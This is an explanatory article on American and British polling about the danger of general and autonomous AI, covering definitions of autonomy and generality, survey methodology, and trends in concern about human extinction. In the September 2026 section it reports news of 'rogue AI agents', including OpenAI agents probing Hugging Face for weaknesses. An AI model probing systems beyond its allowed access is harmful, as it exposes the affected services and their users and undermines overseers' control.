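# Public opinion on the danger of general AI and fully autonomous AI

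## What narrow, general and autonomous AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, from sorting email to writing software. For some years pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked the public whether more powerful future systems will be dangerous, and many people say yes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's national survey *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

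When people answer yes to the survey question "is advanced AI dangerous?", it is hard to tell what they have in mind. "Advanced AI" is a loose survey term for AI well beyond today's, and respondents have to decide for themselves what it means. One person may picture a machine that can do any job a human can, another a machine that acts without asking anyone, and a third a terrorist using a fairly ordinary program. All three can answer yes, and the pollster counts their answers together.

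Quinnipiac's phrase "future AI systems" leaves the same gap, but another question in that poll partly fills it. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm, which researchers call misuse, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least a quarter of the sample must have shared that concern while worrying more about misuse than about autonomous agents.

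### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is how well a system does a task. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Autonomy is how much it does without a person starting, approving or correcting its actions.

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known scheme for grading capability and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its capability scale as running from the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some chosen level. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at the 99th percentile on one game, while the chatbots of about 2024 got the lowest grade over a great many tasks. Raising the chosen level makes any system narrower,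 so a chatbot could be general by the standard of a passable student but rather narrow by the standard of a professor.

Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people at nearly all of those tasks. Some surveys use the term "superhuman AI" instead.

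Writers do not stick to these distinctions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions of AGI, including one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to what others call superintelligence. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Under this definition, a question about AGI is also a question about autonomy. The DeepMind scheme instead grades autonomy on a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system can count as general without ever acting alone.

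An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools such as a web browser. Definitions of this term also vary widely, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven from computer science. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, so a thermostat would count. A much stricter one, from Shavit and colleagues, requires actions that keep serving a goal over a long period without the behaviour being specified in advance.

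Autonomy and generality seem to vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems from 0 to 5 on each property, and the most autonomous of the four is less general than the least autonomous. The most autonomous, a Waymo driverless car, gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. The least autonomous, an early chatbot called ChatGPT-3.5, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, gets 3 for both. These scores are the two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and any one of them could be disputed.

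### Four systems, and one that does not fit

If capability is set aside and the other two properties have only two values each, there are four cells.

| | A person starts, approves or corrects each action | No person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A spam filter whose verdicts a person reviews | A pacemaker, or a robot vacuum |
| General | A chatbot that only answers | An AI agent that runs a long software task |

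The spam filter marks messages as junk, and someone checks the junk folder before anything is deleted. If that person stops checking and the messages are deleted automatically, the filter moves one cell to the right, even though it recognises spam in the same way. So autonomy depends partly on the program and partly on how people use and supervise it.

A pacemaker is barely AI in the modern sense, but it is a clear example of autonomy. It monitors the heart and delivers a pulse when the heart misses a beat. A cardiologist checks the settings occasionally, but nobody approves individual pulses, and patients would not want to wait for approval. A robot vacuum also works without step-by-step approval, though much less is at stake.

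A chatbot can discuss a lease, a poem or a rash, but it produces text and then waits for the user's next message. An agent continues through the steps of a task without waiting for a new message after each one. When a programmer asks for a new feature, the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs the tests and uses the error messages to try again. It may work for hours before the programmer looks at the result.

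A chatbot and an agent can use the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes with the tools people connect to it and where they deploy it. A model gets its generality from training, but much of its autonomy comes from permissions that somebody grants afterwards and could withdraw. This makes it awkward to ask the public about general AI and autonomous AI as if they were separate systems.

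A system's place on the grid is not enough to tell how dangerous it is. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre puts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. That seems right for the vacuum but is less obvious for the driverless car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the car higher than either language model on efficacy, meaning how much a system can change in the world and how much those changes matter. A car acts directly on physical things, and a collision can't be undone. Narrowness does limit how far harm spreads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause serious trouble inside one domain but rarely across many sectors at once.

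A chatbot whose user carries out everything it says can have much the same effect as an autonomous agent, only more slowly. A shop owner might ask it how to run the business and follow each instruction without thinking it over, moving the savings, signing the lease and dismissing the bookkeeper. Strictly by the definition, the chatbot has almost no autonomy, because a person starts the exchange and performs every action, but nobody is checking its instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the term "mediated environment" for a setting in which a system affects the world only through people. They give a system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment 4 out of 5 for efficacy, the same as a system with intermediate influence over physical things.

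The case fits no cell because "a person approves it" can mean that someone can refuse, or that someone actually considers the decision. Usually both are true. They can also differ on the agent's side of the grid, as when a programmer sets an agent to request permission before every command and then clicks "yes" each time without considering the request.

### Intelligence, consciousness and goals of one's own

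Autonomy is different from intelligence, though people often confuse the two. A pacemaker works on its own but isn't intelligent. AlphaGo plays Go better than nearly all professionals, but people still start and end its games.

Confusing autonomy with consciousness is a more persistent mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agency does not require human-like mental states. A robot can find its way across a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two concepts, defining autonomy as the capacity to self-govern and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. The study's American participants, however, tended to infer one from the other. People who read that a fictional AI assistant had feelings and moods rated it about 37 points more autonomous,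 on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read that it had none. In a separate experiment, describing the assistant as autonomous raised its rated sentience by about 30 points. Answers to a poll question about "autonomous" AI may therefore be partly about machines with feelings.

Specialists disagree on whether autonomy requires a system to be able to change its own goals. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 ties autonomy to a system's ability to change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) contrasts this with a plainer definition, the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision or correction. The coding agent has plenty of autonomy by the plainer definition but perhaps none by the ISO one, since the programmer chose the goal. *Towards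 Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a third definition, from Russell and Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that test, a vacuum that maps the flat itself is more autonomous than a pacemaker with fixed rules.

Lay people tend to understand autonomy in the richer sense. When Pauketat and colleagues had 100 Americans rank the capacities that go with autonomy, the core set included free will and changing one's goals, as well as independence from others. The thinner sense, working without supervision, is more useful for thinking about risk, because an unsupervised agent can do damage by pursuing a badly phrased goal that someone else gave it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly rate goals on a separate scale, and reserve its top grade for systems that generate new goals without limit.

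### How surveys measure opinion

In a random sample, also called a probability sample, the pollster selects the people. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, draws home addresses from a near-complete postal list and sends letters to them. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and the company fills quotas, such as a set number of women over 60 or men without a degree, so that the group matches the country on those traits. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type, with about 5,000 adults each, against 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. The random samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

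Much of the extra error seems to come from people who click "yes" whatever the question is. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% in the random samples. This is a concern for any question of the form "do you think AI is a threat?". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an especially bad opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random panel. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at Pew, takes a milder view in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, saying that opt-in polls can come close on the opinion of all adults together and go wrong mainly on young adults and rare views or behaviours.

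The margin of error accounts for chance in who gets sampled. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) at the usual 95% confidence level, and it is largest when p is one half. With 1,067 people, that gives plus or minus 3 points, so if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3 points of the truth. For a subgroup of 160 people, the margin grows to 8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. Weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population, widens it further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives a margin of 2.2 points for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), its weighted poll of 2,000 American adults. The formula gives the same figure without adjusting for weighting, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

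A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording. A closed question offers a list of answers, while an open question lets people use their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election, in which 58% of people chose the economy as the issue that decided their vote when it was on a list, but 35% named it when there was no list. Similarly, a closed question about human survival cannot show how many people would have raised the subject unprompted. Including a middle option also matters. In a recent Pew survey on AI that Roser discusses, 37% chose it. Pew also warns against double-barrelled questions, which combine two questions in one. "Is advanced AI dangerous?" is a less obvious example, because it covers both generality and autonomy.

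Pollsters often test how much wording matters by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the sample. A vignette experiment does the same with a whole description. In one of their vignette experiments, Pauketat and colleagues had 254 American adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. Half read that Corion could not turn itself on and did not act independently. The other half read that it could turn itself on at any time, acted completely independently, and had recently dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Everyone then answered the same questions. Because Corion picks a new goal in the second version, the experiment tests autonomy in the richer, lay sense.

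Participants are randomly assigned a text to read, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text. This holds even in an opt-in sample like this one, from the online survey company Prolific, although such a sample cannot show how worried the country is. The comparison does require that participants be real people. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found likely machine-written text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

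Researchers usually report the size of such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how harmful AI may be, people who read about the autonomous Corion averaged about 0.48 points higher than the others. The typical spread was about 1.7 points, which gives a d of 0.28. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that a random reader of the "autonomous" text would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other text about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 254 people, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.90 points. The same text had a d of 3.20 on how autonomous Corion seemed, with averages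 of 75 and 12 out of 100, so the small difference in harm ratings can't be explained by readers failing to take in the description.

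## What people have in mind when they are asked about AI

Everyone in the Corion experiment read a description before answering, but most polls give people only the word "AI" or a one-sentence definition. Answers about danger therefore depend a good deal on what people already associate with the word.

### From robots to chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that comes to mind, then sorted the answers into categories. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or sound) or large language models (the kind of program behind most current chatbots). Eight percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space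 Odyssey*.

In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), less than 0.5% of respondents named AI agents and less than 0.5% named driverless cars, at most about 25 people in each case. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a type, 16% gave answers that fit no category, and 8% gave no answer.

When asked about AI, people most often think of a system that can do many kinds of tasks but has little autonomy. Hardly anyone thinks first of a system that acts unsupervised. People may know about driverless cars and still not mention them, because the question allowed only one answer and the phrase "type of artificial intelligence" probably made them more likely to think of products they use.

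Robots seem to have been more prominent some years earlier. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of a British online panel for *Scary Robots* (2019). They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who wrote something, 25% mentioned robots, and 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition. About 12% included a hope or a fear, 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", and only 14 mentioned fiction.

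The British figure of 25% for robots and the American figure of 8% seven years later have different bases. The 25% is a share of the people who wrote a description, and is equivalent to about 14% of all 1,078 respondents. The British respondents could also mention robots anywhere in their description, whereas the American question was about the first type that came to mind. Because the surveys also covered different countries, I would be wary of any exact figure for the decline.

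The rise of chatbots is much clearer. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so the British respondents had no comparable product to name. According to Pew Research Center, 49% of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, and the share who had heard "a lot" about AI had risen to 48%, from 26% in December 2022.

Cave and colleagues worried that people who picture robots would fear armed machines and overlook less dramatic problems such as biased algorithms. People who picture a chatbot have a more accurate idea of current AI, but we can't infer from this what they expect of future AI. Cave and colleagues also point out that someone can describe AI sensibly and still hold extreme views about what it will do. Among their respondents, 44% had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, and 30% thought this likely.

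### Which technologies people count as AI

People count more things as AI than the first example that comes to mind. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults about this wider category in June 2018. They randomly gave each person one of four terms, deliberately left undefined: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Everyone then saw the same ten technologies and ticked the ones they thought used what their term described. All ten use AI or machine learning, so a well-informed person in the AI group would have ticked every box.

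In 2018, Americans in that group were more likely to see AI in machines that talk with people or move around without a driver than in online services such as search engines. Social robots were ticked by 64%, virtual assistants such as Siri by 63%, driverless cars by 56%, smart speakers by 55%, and drones that need no human controller by 53%. Fewer ticked industrial robots (40%) or any of the four online services on the list (28% to 36%).

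The answers for software changed with the term:

| Percentage who ticked each technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 |

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, so anything that uses machine learning also uses AI, but respondents did not apply the terms that way. In the group asked about machine learning, 45% said Google Search uses it, compared with 36% in the group asked about AI. For recommendations, the figures were 38% and 28%. With about 500 people in each group, gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps respondents thought of "artificial intelligence" as something more advanced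 than film recommendations.

In its statistical appendix to the survey, the Center for the Governance of AI found that the term affected the answers for nine of the ten technologies, after correcting for multiple tests. Only for social robots were the answers much the same under every term. The answers for industrial robots varied most, with 40% in the AI group and 68% in the robotics group. People evidently did not treat "AI" and "robots" as synonyms, even if many pictured a robot when they heard "AI".

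An empty box did not always mean "no". In the robotics group, 38% did not tick social robots, even though the name includes the word "robots". People who completed the survey unusually quickly or slowly tended to tick fewer boxes. This suggests that, in practice, perhaps 70% of people at most would tick any technology, and virtual assistants were close to that level. The figures for online services were too far below it for inattention alone to explain them.

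Zhang and Dafoe offer another explanation, the "AI effect": people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. Something like this seems to have continued into the chatbot period. iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (2025) describes a Gallup-Telescope survey in which an estimated 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in the past week, and about two-thirds had not realised it.

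Changing the label does not always change people's attitudes. In a separate experiment in the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked randomly assigned groups whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Between 81% and 85% agreed in every group, with no statistically detectable difference between the groups. But the statement is so mild that almost everyone agrees with it, so the label could not have changed the results much.

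### What people know about AI

In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 45% of Americans said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything. These figures had barely changed in a year.

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led project, compared how well people say they understand AI with how they scored on a test. For its report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the project surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026 and asked them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. Daily AI users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

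Random guessing on 12 true-or-false statements would average 50%, so these scores look very poor. They would look somewhat better if respondents could answer "don't know", because those answers would lower the score without being mistakes. The sample was also opt-in, so careless answers could pull the average towards 50%. The comparison between daily users and everyone else is more informative, since both took the same test. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. That may be right, but daily users differ from other people in many ways. Schumann reported for the university that in the project's first wave, in late 2024, people with more income and education knew more about AI.

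Many Americans also don't know what LLM stands for. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 of them in April 2026, 34% correctly chose or gave "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Among daily users, 41% were right. The difference between age groups was larger, from 60% in Generation Z to 18% among Baby Boomers. This is a weak test of understanding, though, since a person can use a chatbot sensibly without knowing what the abbreviation stands for.

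People can know a fact about AI without knowing the term for it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Only 40% agreed that they knew what people mean by "hallucination", the term for an AI system making things up. Yet 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. A pollster who asked only about the word would have underestimated how many people understood the problem.

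People probably get much of this knowledge from what they see on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 American participants scenarios involving a fictional chatbot, such as one in which a user wants nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists checked which kind each scenario illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as hallucination, but often missed those that came from the developer's earlier decisions, such as how to collect data.

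Users can see that a chatbot is general by asking it about a recipe and then about a lease. The permissions that make an agent autonomous are mostly settings, and people who have never used an agent have had little reason to think about them before a survey asks about autonomy.

### Whether people think AI acts alone

Eom and colleagues came closer to asking about autonomy, with two statements about generative AI. In their survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed, and a quarter chose the middle option. Twenty-two percent agreed that these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 53% disagreed.

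Both statements are ambiguous. People might agree that AI only does what it is told because they think it acts only when prompted, or because they think it has no wishes of its own. The statement about supervision combines autonomy with competence. People should disagree with it if they think AI can act alone but would do so badly, or if they think it cannot act alone at all. We can therefore infer from the 53% that many people distrust unsupervised AI decisions, but not whether they believe AI already acts unsupervised.

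Every respondent also read in the survey's introduction that some AI technologies can work without human supervision. This makes the 41.5% more striking, although the sentence was about AI in general, and the survey later described generative AI as "a tool". Because everyone read the same text, the results cannot show how people would have answered without it.

### "AGI" and "AI agent"

No survey seems to have asked the public what "AGI" or "AI agent" means, so the available evidence is indirect. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 US adults and defined "AI agent" at the start, because non-experts might not know the term. It also showed participants pictures of chatbots and robots as examples, which may have given them a broader idea of an agent than a programmer has.

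YouGov asked people how much they would let an AI agent spend on shopping without their final approval. A respondent who had never heard of AI agents could tell from the question that an agent can buy things on its own.

A pollster who asked about "AGI" would first have to decide which of the competing definitions to treat as correct. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which includes autonomy, as Aguirre's does. Some pollsters avoid the abbreviation. The Future of Life Institute, for example, asked about "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. These phrases are easier to understand, but they describe how capable a system is and don't specify how autonomous it is.

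### What a pollster can assume

A pollster can safely assume that American adults have heard of AI and will most likely think of a chatbot. It is riskier to assume that they understand "general AI". Many people have used a system that can do a wide range of tasks, but there is no evidence that they connect this experience with the phrase, which they could easily take to mean "AI in general". "Autonomous" is more familiar, but Pauketat and colleagues found that lay people include free will in its meaning, so a respondent may be thinking of a machine with a will of its own when the pollster means one that nobody supervises.

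Survey questions do better to describe generality or autonomy than to name it, but the description has to keep the two separate. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, which describes generality in plain terms and doesn't mention supervision. However, everyone in the survey also read a definition of AI as able to perform tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions", so some respondents may have pictured machines that were autonomous as well as general.

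## How many people think advanced AI is dangerous

In 2026, the share of Americans who told pollsters that AI might wipe out humanity ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled said human extinction because of AI was likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two figures are compatible because people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, so neither figure alone should be taken as the share of people who think advanced AI is dangerous.

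### The warnings of September 2026

Most of the newest figures come from the weeks after a burst of alarming news. In the second week of September, a researcher quit Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also describes a long essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

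The London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September for the news outlet Politico, and asked how much risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Most of the remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

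Both outlets report that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk, though the three answers add up to 63%. "Terrified" is also too strong a word for people who chose "moderate", and without them the figure falls to 37%. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because a respondent may be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to.

When Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", a question Roser quotes in full, only 25% said they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac released the poll on 30 September and presented it as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". A story that month, also in The Express Tribune, reported that OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

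Other polls from these weeks also found concern about AI, but they measured different things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. An October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Respondents could have given that answer because they were worried about jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, the latest fieldwork in Roser's comparison, and found that 17% considered AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one.

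Polls from before and after the September warnings give no sign that the warnings caused these high numbers. Quinnipiac asked the same question both times, and 55% of Americans said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% in September. On the pace of development, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll from May in which 71% already said "too fast", more than in AP-NORC's October poll. Because the pollsters differ, this isn't good evidence of a fall, but it shows no jump either.

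YouGov's polling suggests a larger shift in opinion. Its survey of 18 to 21 September was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Perhaps the warnings changed what people thought about the worst case but not their view of everyday AI. Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life would not measure that change.

The two September polls also found party gaps of different sizes. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", against 29% of Republicans. The gap was 10 points for the milder answer and 24 for the stronger one, so Republicans may still see danger in AI, though fewer of them call it very serious.

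### Trends since 2015

Concern had been growing well before September 2026, though not steadily. Monmouth University polls found that 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in January 2023 were very or somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. ChatGPT had been out for only about two months by the second poll, so some of the increase probably came before its release.

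Pew's best-known question on AI is about mood more than danger. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited. Nearly all of that rise came in 2023, as the share was still 38% in December 2022 and had reached 52% by August 2023. Roser points out that the 2021 question was slightly different. Pew introduced it with a short definition of AI that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which may have made AI sound less threatening.

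In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The latest rise was steepest among adults under 30, for whom the figure was 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac's similar question gives a higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) puts it at 55% in March, up 11 points from April 2025. Much of the difference from Gallup probably comes from the answer options. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, while only 9% chose "more good". Quinnipiac offers no middle option, and 34% chose "more good" in March. Among people who picked a side, 81% were negative in Gallup's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's, so the middle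 option evidently draws many people who would otherwise lean positive. The answer options may not explain the whole difference, because Quinnipiac asks about people's own daily lives while Gallup asks about society.

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% of US adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. That total was 43% in a November 2023 survey of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and was back up to 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

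Americans were about as concerned about extinction in early 2026 as they had been three years earlier. The dip in between fits Gallup's series but not Pew's, which hardly changed in those years. Perhaps the first wave of chatbot news frightened people, familiarity then calmed them, and something in 2025 or 2026 made them worried again. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The overall share of people who are concerned has stayed steady, but liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

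Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, may have found part of the reason. In one round of tests, it told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The same three men were prominent in the September warnings. Party politics may also matter, since President Trump has dismissed fears about extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust doesn't necessarily make people doubt the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half thought the AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

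### Britain and other countries

British opinion is similar. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over. Of these, 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, 48% that they would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% that it is positive for humanity.

The 41% can't be compared directly with YouGov's American survey from the same spring, in which 23% said they were "scared" about advances in AI. The two figures don't show that Britons are nearly twice as frightened, because the surveys used different kinds of question. King's asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. YouGov gave them a list of feelings that included "cautious", which 54% chose, and "concerned", which 47% chose, so people with mild worries had a better word than "scared" available. The September news seems to have reached Britain too, where YouGov published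 *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it called a series of warnings that week.

Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries is the best evidence for a wider comparison, because Pew asked the same question everywhere. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% in South Korea. Americans are therefore among the more worried, and the American figures in the rest of this section are not a reliable guide to opinion worldwide. Because the question was about daily life, the results don't show whether South Koreans also worry less about extinction.

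### How 41% became 73%

Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. About six months later, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The questions differed in several ways, so these results don't mean that fear almost doubled. Another YouGov survey, taken between the two, allows a rough estimate of how much each difference matters.

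| Pollster and date | What people were asked about | Concerned | Not concerned | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18 February to 1 March | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | 45% | about 14% |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 25% | about 2% |

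The two YouGov questions are nearly identical except that one asks about "a technology" and the other about AI. The share of people concerned was only 4 points higher for AI, and with samples of 2,177 and 1,099 people, that difference could easily be chance. Logically, the share should be higher for the broader question. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that some technology will, and the broader question also covers other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Perhaps people answering it didn't run through the possibilities, and the word "AI" brought a specific one to mind.

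Part of the remaining 28-point gap between YouGov's question about AI and Quinnipiac's may be due to how easily people could say they were unsure. YouGov's respondents could click "not sure", and 18% did. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and only about 2% gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which reduces the gap to about 20 points. This assumes that undecided people would divide in the same way as everyone else if pressed, which may not be true.

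YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asks about the much weaker claim that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can sincerely tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned and tell YouGov that they are not very concerned. The difference is slightly smaller because YouGov asks about "the possibility that" AI will end the human race.

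Polls from 2023 help here, since the news of September 2026 can't have affected them. That year, 76% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, believed that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. YouGov's "will cause" question got 46%. The 30-point gap is about as large as the one in 2026. But the Institute asked what people believed and YouGov asked how concerned they were, and it is easier to accept that something could happen than to worry about it. Monmouth, which asked about worry and also used "could", got 55%, only 9 points above YouGov. So the effect of "could" may be anywhere from modest to very large.

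When YouGov asked its "end of humanity" question in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If moderates were somewhere in between, the national figure was at most 61%, which is 16 points above the 45% of the spring. If the three groups were about equal in size and moderates were halfway between the other two, the national figure was around 52%, a rise of 7 points. Even among liberals, the figure was 12 points below the one Quinnipiac found for the whole country.

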